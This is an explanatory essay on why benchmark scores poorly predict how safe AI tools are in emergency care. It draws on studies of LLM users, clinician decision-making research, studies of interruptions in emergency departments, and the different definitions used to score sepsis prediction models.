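# Why benchmark accuracy does not predict how safe AI is in fast-paced clinical work

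## What a benchmark score measures, and what safety requires

Emergency care includes the call to a dispatcher, the ambulance, the emergency department and the first hours of treatment in hospital. AI systems are now used at most of these stages. Some are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations, such as an alert that a patient may have sepsis or a suggested urgency level for someone who has just walked in. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and write documents. Doctors consult them about diagnoses, and many patients ask them what to do before phoning anyone.

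Most of the evidence for these systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with agreed answers that developers use to score AI systems. The best known in medicine, MedQA, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and LLMs have been passing it for years. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, treat such tests as little more than an early signal, because they mostly reward recall and often show a case at only a single moment. In emergency work, where the situation changes while people decide and delay can cause harm, whether a high score goes with safer care has varied a lot from one system to the next.

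### The accuracy measures

The same few measures appear in almost every evaluation. The top three rows of the table use a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have some condition. The software flags 180 patients, and 90 of those have it.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases a test flags | 90 of 100 true cases: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases it leaves unflagged | 810 of 900 non-cases: 90% |
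| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who have the condition, which falls as the condition gets rarer | 90 of 180 flagged patients: 50% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | At 0.80, the true case gets the higher score in 80 of 100 random pairs |
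| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 turn out to have the condition |

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most quoted figure and the easiest to inflate. McKinney and colleagues give the standard example of a model that answers "negative" every time. If 5% of a hospital's notes document a condition, that model is 95% accurate but misses every case.

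AUROC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, but a working alert uses just one, and staff experience only the sensitivity and false alarms at that cut-off. AUROC also ignores calibration. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient whose real risk is 20% could appear on the screen as 10%.

All of these measures compare an output with an answer key. There are no staff in them, and nothing happens to the patient afterwards.

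### From a correct output to a safer patient

Safety, by contrast, depends on how much harm occurs when people use the system compared with how much would have occurred without it. A correct output can reduce that harm only by changing what somebody does. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, follows decision theory in defining the value of information as the expected utility of the new course of action minus that of carrying on as before. If nobody changes course, the value is zero, however accurate the information was. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review of shared health records, describes the same idea as a sequence in which someone uses the system, retrieves information and makes a decision, and the outcome changes. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next.

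For an AI system in an emergency department, the links are roughly these: the output must arrive before the decision, someone must see it, it must tell them something they would otherwise have missed, they must believe it, and they must act on it. The next table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic for 100 patients.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Patients left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
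| The output is correct | 0.95 | 95.0 |
| It arrives in time | 0.90 | 85.5 |
| Someone sees it | 0.80 | 68.4 |
| It adds something new | 0.30 | 20.5 |
| They believe it | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| They act on it | 0.80 | 11.5 |

So a system that is 95% accurate changes the care of 11 or 12 patients in 100. Raising its accuracy to 99% increases that number to 12.0. Keeping accuracy at 95% but having staff see the output 95% of the time, instead of 80%, increases it to 13.6. In practice, the links depend on one another. For example, the patients whom staff would have got wrong are probably the harder ones, and the software is likely to do worse on those as well.

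Wrong outputs pass through the same chain. In the example there are 5 of them per 100 patients, and they do harm when they replace a correct judgement. Staff in this department would have judged 70 patients in 100 correctly. If they give up a correct judgement for a wrong output 35% of the time, about 0.7 patients in 100 end up worse off, while 11.5 gain. With a more experienced team that would have missed only 5 patients in 100 instead of 30, 1.9 gain and 1.0 end up worse off, even though the software and its benchmark score are the same.

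Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often an AI assistant's advice corrected physicians and how often it misled them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then could revise their answers after seeing an LLM-based assistant's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Physicians who were initially wrong accepted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were initially right kept their answer despite incorrect advice 64.6% of the time.

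The difference was linked to the citations. When physicians judged that at least one source supported the assistant's answer, uptake of correct advice rose from 34.0% to 76.9%, but resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92.0% to 34.8%. The comparison for incorrect advice covers only 25 and 23 decisions, and the physicians' own ratings determined the groups, so it shows only an association. Still, it poses a problem for designers, because whatever persuades people to believe correct outputs may well persuade them to believe wrong ones too. That could lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to fail to act when it wrongly gives no warning.

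### Members of the public with a capable model

The clearest measurement of the gap between how a model performs alone and how people perform when using it comes from outside the hospital. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scenarios to work through as if at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions a sensible person ought to consider.

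Participants then had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions they based it on. Three groups each had access to an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all current when the study ran in autumn 2024). A control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

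The drop from 95% to 34% is for naming conditions. Choosing what to do is closer to safety, and on that task the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, statistically no different from the control group. The gap is much smaller on this task, and the models' own score is much lower. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the larger gap. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched the doctors' list, so listing more conditions gave more chances to be right, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. Even so, using the models gave people no measurable help on either task, although the models scored higher on their own.

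The transcripts give some idea of why. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in 7 of those the missing details came up later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

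Even so, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The researchers also had to replace 98 participants because the models timed out without replying, a more basic failure that someone running a benchmark would handle by rerunning the question.

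Bean and colleagues tested whether existing evaluations could have predicted these results. They scored the same models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also tried a popular alternative, in which a second LLM plays the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than human users did, and their results across the ten scenarios were unrelated to the human results.

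Part of the problem is that a written test case already contains the findings a doctor would have to draw out of the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient says and an organized clinical case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is most of the work of diagnosis. In a classic outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

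Models can do some of this work themselves if their developers set them up for it. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 users of a fitness app to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. This is good evidence that developers can improve the conversation. However, accuracy here means that the diagnosis a clinician had given the user appeared among the chatbot's top five. It does not measure what users went on to believe or do.

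A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes some failures of this kind to the test format, which barred the model from asking questions and made it answer with one of four letters. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points when the test used a natural exchange instead.

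### Where the 61 points went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalyzed the data from Bean's experiment and tried to work out how much of the fall in score came from each of the benchmark's assumptions. They started from the benchmark, relaxed one assumption at a time, and recorded how many points the score dropped with each change.

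Performance was 95% when doctors wrote the queries and the model answered once. It fell to 83% when patients wrote the queries and the model still gave a single reply. Letting the exchange run over several turns lowered it further, to 64%. That figure measures what the model concluded in the conversation. Performance was another 30 points lower, at 34%, when measured by what the person wrote down at the end.

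The transcripts suggest how more conversation can lead to worse results, as in the 19-point drop, even though it should provide more information. In two of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the model was right at first but added wrong suggestions as the user gave more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a stray phrase.

Raman and colleagues call the query and conversation assumptions "task assumptions", because anyone with a sample of real conversations can test them. A benchmark that used patients' own words over several turns would have exposed those 31 points before release. The remaining 30 come from an "outcome assumption" that the user does what the model recommends, and testing it requires watching people decide. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a model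 that correctly identifies appendicitis for a patient who dismisses the advice, with the same result for the patient as if the model had been wrong.

They caution that the split depends on the order of the steps. Had they moved to multi-turn conversation first and to patients' wording second, the 12 and 19 points might have been quite different, because a vague opening message and a wandering conversation make each other worse. The 31-point total would not change, because the first and last conditions would be the same. They also caution that the numbers come from one experiment and may not hold for other models or users.

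Raman and colleagues got the figure of 30 by subtraction, so it contains everything they did not model, including any effect of the scoring rule. It is probably safest to read the result as "about half", which is roughly how they use it when they argue for testing in stages, with real users before release.

As a rough cross-check, the simulated patients in Bean's own data scored 60.7%, close to the 64% that remains once both task assumptions are removed. One would expect this if a simulated patient mostly repeats what the model told it and a real one often does not, but it could also be a coincidence.

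### How far benchmark scores track safety

There is still decent evidence that benchmark scores carry some information about safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores harm directly. Its 100 core cases derive from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated every action for appropriateness and for how badly it could harm a patient. A model can therefore fail by recommending something harmful (commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (omission).

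In the first version of the study, from December 2025, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors and about half of harmful errors of all grades. A 2026 revision with newer models put omissions above 80% of severe errors and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. A doctor checking the output will find an omitted blood test harder to catch than a wrong drug dose, because the dose is visible on the screen, while an answer that leaves out the test reads just as well as a complete one.

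In the 2025 version of the same study, the best model outscored ten internists, who are generalist doctors for adults, by 9.7 points on safety. The revision also compared the models with doing nothing, a comparison that AI evaluations tend to omit. Doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested.

Across models, the 2025 safety score correlated with two general-purpose measures of AI ability. The correlation was r = 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and r = 0.64 with LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer. MedQA, the medical exam, correlated only with a different subscore, Restraint, which rewards models for holding back from unsuitable actions.

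A correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 is respectable, but it means that only 37% to 41% of the variation in safety (the square of the correlation) is associated with the benchmark score. The gain in prediction is smaller still. If a blind guess at a model's safety score is typically off by 10 points, a guess based on its benchmark score is typically off by about 8. If two models are picked at random, and both scores follow a bell curve, the one with the higher benchmark score is also the safer one about 71% or 72% of the time. That is useful when no other evidence is available, but it will usually be less useful to a hospital whose shortlist contains only top-scoring models, because correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores narrows.

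The correlation also doesn't measure the level of harm. As McKinney and colleagues point out, correlation measures only whether two quantities vary together, not whether they agree. Every model on a list could be dangerous and the correlation could still be perfect. Both sets of scores also come from tests of models working alone, so the correlation covers only the top row of the chain and leaves out everything that happens once a person reads the output.

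In their revision, Wu and colleagues added a trial in which 101 practising generalist physicians, 21 of them in emergency medicine, each worked through six cases. The physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with search engines and reference works, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Those who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left out many of its suitable recommendations. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot's. The cases were outpatient questions, mostly of low urgency, of the kind a doctor can send by email and wait to have answered.

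## How emergency staff decide, and what interruptions do to their work

Emergency staff work fast and seldom get questions that can wait for an emailed answer. Until the 1980s, psychologists mostly studied decisions in the laboratory, often by watching students choose from a set of options. Naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty, developed largely through research on firefighters.

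### The fireground studies

In the 1980s, the standard account of a good decision was that the decision maker lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters, and picks the highest total. Gary Klein, a psychologist working for the US Army, doubted that anyone could do this in a burning building, and guessed that fire commanders would compare just two options. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first person he interviewed, a fire chief, told him "I don't make decisions" and warned that the interview would therefore be short.

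He was fairly typical. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have acted differently, whether or not he realised it. In 127 of them (81%), the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. They found signs that he had compared options in fewer than 12%. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

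The interview technique became known as the critical decision method. The commander first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then built a timeline and asked, at each decision point, what the commander had seen, what he knew and what else he might have done. If the commander couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewer asked what a foolish novice might have tried. The idea is that people are poor at explaining why they decided something but better at recalling what they noticed, and the researcher can work out the reasons from that.

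The interviewers pushed first for evidence of deliberation and accepted other accounts only when they found none, so the method was biased against the study's result. But the accounts came from memory, the researchers inferred many of the decision points themselves, and they did not formally check whether two people would code an incident the same way. They were also studying how commanders decided, and did not measure how often the decisions were right.

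Researchers have since used the method in emergency medicine. For *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management*, emergency physicians and heart specialists each spent two hours recalling the case of one acutely ill child with congenital heart disease. By comparing the two sets of interviews, the designers identified which of the emergency physicians' needs the existing tools did not meet.

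### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues turned their findings into the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, recognising a situation as typical gives an experienced person several things at once:

- which cues deserve attention
- expectancies, meaning what ought to happen next
- which goals are realistic
- a typical action

If the action seems plainly right, the person carries it out. If they have some doubt, they first imagine carrying it out in this particular place, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the imagined action fails, they alter it or drop it for the next most typical one. Because they consider options one at a time and stop at the first that will work, they nearly always have an action ready if time runs out.

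One rescue described by Klein and colleagues shows how a commander used mental simulation. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger everyone. A second standard device had the same problem. He tried to think of a new way to use it, but every way he thought of was too complicated to explain to his crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He considered all these options in less than a minute.

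The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and she slipped out of it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. People who take the first workable option can decide quickly, but they may never think of a better one.

Expectancies matter because their failure can warn a commander that he has misread the situation. Another commander led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had too little effect, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the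 effect of the water, which normally go together.

### One patient, as a case and as a test question

An invented patient shows how this might go in an emergency department.

| Time | What the doctor learns | What she makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | A man of 68 has pain in his left side. He had a kidney stone ten years ago. His blood pressure is 146/85. | Probably another stone. He should be restless, and a painkiller should help. The goals are to relieve the pain and confirm the stone with a scan when there is a slot. |
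| 14:40 | A passing nurse mentions that he nearly fainted on the way to the toilet. | That doesn't fit. She leaves another patient to look at him. |
| 14:43 | He is grey and lying very still. His blood pressure is 104/60. | People with stones tend to writhe. This could be a leaking aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The goal is now to get him to a surgeon alive. |
| 14:46 | An ultrasound at the bedside shows a widened artery. | The usual next step is a detailed scan. She imagines him collapsing in the scanner, so she calls the surgeon first and goes with him. |

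As a test question, the same case would be two lines long. A 68-year-old man has pain in his side, near-fainting, a blood pressure of 104/60 and a widened aorta on ultrasound. What is the most likely diagnosis? A good medical student or any recent LLM would get this right, but the question includes the ultrasound result, and the hard part was deciding to do the ultrasound. The doctor did it because of a remark she might easily have missed, and because she knew how people with kidney stones usually behave.

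At 14:05 a stone was a reasonable working diagnosis. A test that compared her diagnosis at that point with the final answer would have marked her wrong, while one that started at 14:46 would have marked her right. Neither would have measured how long she took to change her mind, which probably mattered most to the patient.

### What experienced emergency clinicians do

According to *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, emergency clinicians often find it hard to explain how they reached a diagnosis, partly because the process isn't linear and involves several people. To study this process, researchers have to watch clinicians work or interview them about particular cases.

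ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* (2026) summarises interviews about difficult diagnoses with 43 experienced practitioners from three emergency departments. In 63.3% of the cases, the clinician had connected the symptoms through a story about what caused what and where the illness was heading. Clinicians listed all the possible diagnoses and ruled them in or out in only 30% of the cases. They often had a working diagnosis within moments of seeing the patient and then looked for information to confirm or refine it.

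Much of the skill was in noticing things such as a patient's skin colour, the sound of their breathing or the way they moved. Other skills, such as knowing how to get a scan quickly or win a family's trust, had little to do with diagnosis. The interviewees also treated their own unease as a reason to revisit their assumptions.

The clinicians worried a lot about fixation, which is settling too early on one finding or explanation. An obvious injury can draw attention from a less visible but more dangerous one. A relative who says "it's always a UTI" (a urinary tract infection) can lead staff to miss a heart problem. Many of the experienced clinicians had made such mistakes and had developed habits to prevent them, commonly by looking at the data before hearing anyone else's opinion. One clinician never wanted to be told that an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical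 activity, was normal before reading it. Software that prints its interpretation at the top of the page makes this habit hard to keep, and later studies of automation bias are relevant to how much that matters.

These results fit Klein's model well, but the fit may be overstated. ShadowBox is Klein's company, and the researchers set out to study successful diagnosis. People who describe how they solved a hard case naturally tell it as a story. The interviews are decent evidence that experienced clinicians think this way, but they can't show how often a convincing story was wrong.

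In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians and used the idea of situational awareness, whose three levels are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. They argue that novices can recognise patterns as well as anyone, but have fewer patterns to draw on and lose track of the scene more easily when they have a lot to handle. They also cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards, both of which a test that scored only the checklist would have missed.

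### The case against intuition

Researchers in the rival heuristics and biases school trust intuition much less. Their best-known figure, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, spent years showing that confident people, including experts, make predictable mistakes. In 2009 he and Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the result of a long attempt to find out where they disagreed.

The case for doubting clinicians' judgment goes back to 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by clinicians, mostly psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later meta-analysis covered 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed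 no difference.

One reason is that clinicians are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge psychological test profiles from 861 patients, then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were usually more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same policy every time.

Another worry is that a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. This is a problem for emergency clinicians who reason through stories, because a good story is a set of facts that fit together. If a kidney stone would explain the pain and the patient has had one before, the doctor may feel surer of the diagnosis than those two weak clues justify.

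Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, so that what the expert sees helps predict what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. In critical decision interviews, they described a range of cues, including some new to the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

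Long experience without accurate feedback can teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician was famous for predicting which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was probably infecting them himself and making his predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein say that medicine offers fairly valid cues, but that doctors have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill at some tasks and little at others. In emergency departments, feedback may explain much of the difference. A doctor who gives fluids to a patient in shock finds out within minutes whether the blood pressure rises, but one who sends a patient home with indigestion may never hear that the patient was treated for a heart attack at another hospital two days later. Emergency staff's sense that a patient is about to collapse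 therefore probably deserves more trust than their sense that a patient is safe to go home.

By the same reasoning, Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better than people in two situations. One is when the cues are weak, because algorithms can find faint regularities and use them consistently. The other is when the task is so predictable that people make errors mainly through lapses of attention. But an algorithm needs many similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that don't change much. All three may be missing when a patient has an unusual illness and the department is unusually crowded.

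### How often people interrupt emergency doctors

Emergency doctors often don't get to finish a thought, while the doctors in both lines of research usually do. In *Emergency department workplace interruptions*, Chisholm, Collison and colleagues (2000) observed emergency physicians at work to find out whether they were "interrupt-driven". Aviation researchers had already linked interruptions to fatal errors, but hardly anyone had studied them in emergency departments. Chisholm's team repeated the study about a decade later, and the frequency of interruptions had changed little, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Physicians had a median of 65 to 70 interactions with other people every two hours, and almost half of the interruptions made them switch to another task.

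For *The multitasking clinician* (2007), Laxmisan, Hakimzada and colleagues observed an adult emergency department in New York over three months, usually for about three hours at a time, and interviewed six of its staff. Senior physicians were interrupted more often than the residents (doctors in training) they supervised. Nurses tended to interrupt briefly, while residents interrupted less often but for longer, usually to discuss a new patient.

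Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* describes a time and motion study that Westbrook and colleagues published in 2010. Observers timed doctors' tasks in the emergency department of a 400-bed teaching hospital. A Sydney team did similar work in another teaching hospital in 2014. The table shows all the figures converted to hourly rates.

| Doctors observed | Interruptions per hour |
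|---|---|
| New York, senior physicians | 6.7 |
| New York, residents | 4.3 |
| Chisholm's follow-up, academic hospitals | 6.0 |
| Chisholm's follow-up, community hospitals | 3.0 |
| 400-bed teaching hospital, 2010 study | 6.6 |
| Sydney teaching hospital, 2014 | 7.9 |

The studies didn't all define an interruption the same way. In Sydney, for instance, an event counted only if it made the doctor change task. Even so, a doctor in a teaching hospital can expect an interruption roughly every eight to fourteen minutes.

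### Whether interruptions cause errors

The Sydney team studied prescribing by having two observers shadow 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours. A pharmacist who hadn't seen the observers' notes then checked the prescriptions. The 239 medication orders contained 208 errors. Most were procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing unit, and 27 were clinical, such as choosing the wrong drug. About 94% of all the errors were minor or insignificant.

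Physicians made clinical errors at 2.8 times the usual rate when someone interrupted them while prescribing (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5), but interruptions had no clear effect on procedural errors. When physicians multitasked, procedural errors rose by 86%, with no significant effect on clinical errors. The researchers think interruptions increased clinical errors because choosing a drug takes more thought than writing it down, so physicians have more to lose track of when interrupted.

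A test of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else, gave some support to this. Each extra 10 points out of 75 was associated with 19% fewer errors. Poor sleep was associated with a sixteenfold rise in clinical errors, but the size of that estimate is unreliable because it comes from 27 errors and only 11 observation sessions after poor sleep. The threefold figure for interruptions is based on the same 27 errors. Doctors also weren't interrupted at random, although the team found no sign that workload explained the results.

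Experiments on diagnosis have not found the same harm. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) gave residents written cases and interrupted some of the residents partway through. In the first experiment, with 42 residents, the interruption was a word puzzle, and the interrupted group scored 0.88 out of 2 against 0.91 for the others. But the interrupted residents saw the whole case again after the puzzle, which made it easy to recover. In the second experiment, with 78 residents, the interruptions were realistic requests from colleagues, and nobody could go back to the first half of the case. Interrupted residents scored 0.95 against 0.94 for the others, though they took significantly longer. A third experiment added time pressure and again found no loss of accuracy.

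The second experiment credibly suggests that doctors can remember a half-read case rather well, and that interruptions disrupt their reasoning less than one might think. But no patient got worse and no test result went missing while they were away, and the screen brought them straight back to the task. This kind of experiment can't detect the harm done when people forget to return to a task or return too late, which may be the main way interruptions do harm.

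*Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies from emergency departments and found that only one had directly examined errors in the task. The others mostly reported workload, stress and disrupted work. The review concludes that nobody has yet established that interruptions harm patients in emergency departments, but this partly reflects the lack of evidence.

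### Coming back to the task

A doctor returning from an interruption has to remember that she had a task, find where she stopped and recall what she had in mind. This is easier if she left something visible, such as a half-written form, than if she was interrupted mid-thought. In New York, Laxmisan and colleagues saw that most clinicians finished the small step they were on before turning to the interruption, unless the interruption seemed more urgent. This probably makes resuming easier, but it requires clinicians to judge the urgency of every interruption, which is tiring.

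In the 2010 time and motion study, doctors did not return to 18.5% of interrupted tasks. Given the study's other figures, this is roughly one task per doctor per hour. Some of those tasks may no longer have needed doing, or a colleague may have done them, so we can't count them all as errors.

The same study found that interrupted tasks were shorter than expected, once the researchers corrected for the fact that longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. At 6.6 interruptions an hour arriving at random, a one-minute task has about a 10% chance of being interrupted and a ten-minute task about 67%. Before this correction, interrupted tasks appeared to take longer than uninterrupted ones. Doctors may have been hurrying to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners.

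Emergency work also depends heavily on prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right time later. A senior physician in New York knows to look for blood results about an hour and a half after sending the sample. Nobody reminds her, and she may see several other patients in the meantime. If the laboratory's machine breaks, her estimate no longer holds, and she has to keep interrupting her work to check. Laxmisan and colleagues suggest an automatic message when results are ready. This simple software might well prevent more harm than a better list of possible diagnoses, even though it would score nothing on a diagnostic benchmark.

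Such a message would be one more interruption, but doctors need some interruptions. In the aneurysm example, the nurse's interruption may have saved the man's life. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* gives a common real example, in which someone brings a doctor the ECG of a patient who has just arrived with chest pain. The ECG may show a heart attack that needs immediate treatment, and a department that banned interruptions would delay the reading. In the simulation, doctors read such ECGs while listening to a student describe another patient, and switching between the two tasks was not associated with how accurately they read the ECGs.

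### What a fixed test case removes

Written cases come with the history already taken. One of the cases in Alajaji and colleagues describes a woman with muscle weakness who also feels hot and sweaty, has lost weight despite eating normally and has trembling hands. Together these symptoms point to an overactive thyroid. In practice, doctors would choose which of these to ask about or look for first based on what they already suspected. Test designers can imitate some of this by releasing a case in stages, but a finding that only turns up if someone looks for it is harder to imitate.

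Test cases also come one at a time, while emergency doctors have to divide their time among several patients. *SPRINT Through Tasks*, a course for emergency residents, gives the example of a doctor with eight patients awaiting a decision about where they go next, four patients nobody has seen yet and two procedures to do. Those 14 tasks can be done in more than 87 billion different orders. Most of the differences between these orders don't matter, but some do, and the best order changes whenever an ambulance arrives. Some training programmes now assess residents with several simulated patients at once, as *A novel approach* describes. Even a correct suggestion from an AI system can take time away from other patients. If the system makes ten suggestions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to read and check, the doctor has five fewer minutes in that hour for everyone else.

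Goals also change during an emergency. In one of the apartment fires that Klein and colleagues studied, the commander found flames in a laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor. Then he saw smoke coming from the roof at the front of the building. He realised that the fire had spread too far, called for more crews and switched to getting people out. The front stairway, which hadn't mattered a minute earlier, now had to stay clear. Goals change in a similar way when an emergency department fills up. Staff in New York told Laxmisan's team that they then concentrate on finding and stabilising patients who are in danger, and everything else comes second. Advice to run a thorough list of tests might therefore be good for a patient when the department is quiet but bad for the same patient when it is busy.

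Finally, emergency staff have to choose when to decide. Fire commanders are supposed to look over the whole scene before acting, but one who saw flames coming through a factory wall stopped his inspection and ordered the hoses on at once. Another went down into a restaurant basement to find the fire before sending for hoses, then had to run back up several flights of stairs to fetch the crew. An emergency doctor must also choose whether to treat now or wait an hour for a blood test. Benchmark questions remove this choice because they provide complete information and require an immediate answer.

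Timing also seems to affect how well software works. Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, reviewed 83 studies and sorted them by whether the software gave its information before or after the doctor had a working diagnosis. Before that point, 6 of 18 automatic alerts had a beneficial effect, compared with 8 of 9 tools that doctors could consult when they chose. Alerts did much better after that point, where 16 of the 17 that warned about unnecessary scans improved at least one outcome.

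Counting successes like this is crude, because the studies measured different things and some were much larger than others. The early alerts were also meant to do something harder than stop a needless scan. Still, Born and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that doctors are taking in too much at the start of a case to attend to an alert they didn't request. Among the early alerts meant to make doctors follow guidelines, the three that worked each called for a single action, such as one blood test or one report, while the five that failed called for several.

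## Sepsis alerts in hospital records

Sepsis alerts mostly belong to this early group, since hospitals want them to reach staff before anyone has a working diagnosis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 49 million people a year develop sepsis worldwide and about 11 million of them die. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but early sepsis can look like flu, dehydration or an ordinary infection. Hundreds of US hospitals now use software that checks every patient's record for signs of sepsis around the clock.

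### When sepsis begins

No single test detects sepsis, so to check whether a model predicted it, researchers apply a rule to past records to determine who had sepsis and when it began. The most common rule in research, Sepsis-3, requires suspected infection (staff took a sample for culture and gave antibiotics) and a clear worsening in a score of organ function. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals, is based on organ problems together with general signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. Public health agencies have a third rule, the Adult Sepsis Event.

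Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied all three rules to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same model against each.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
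| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

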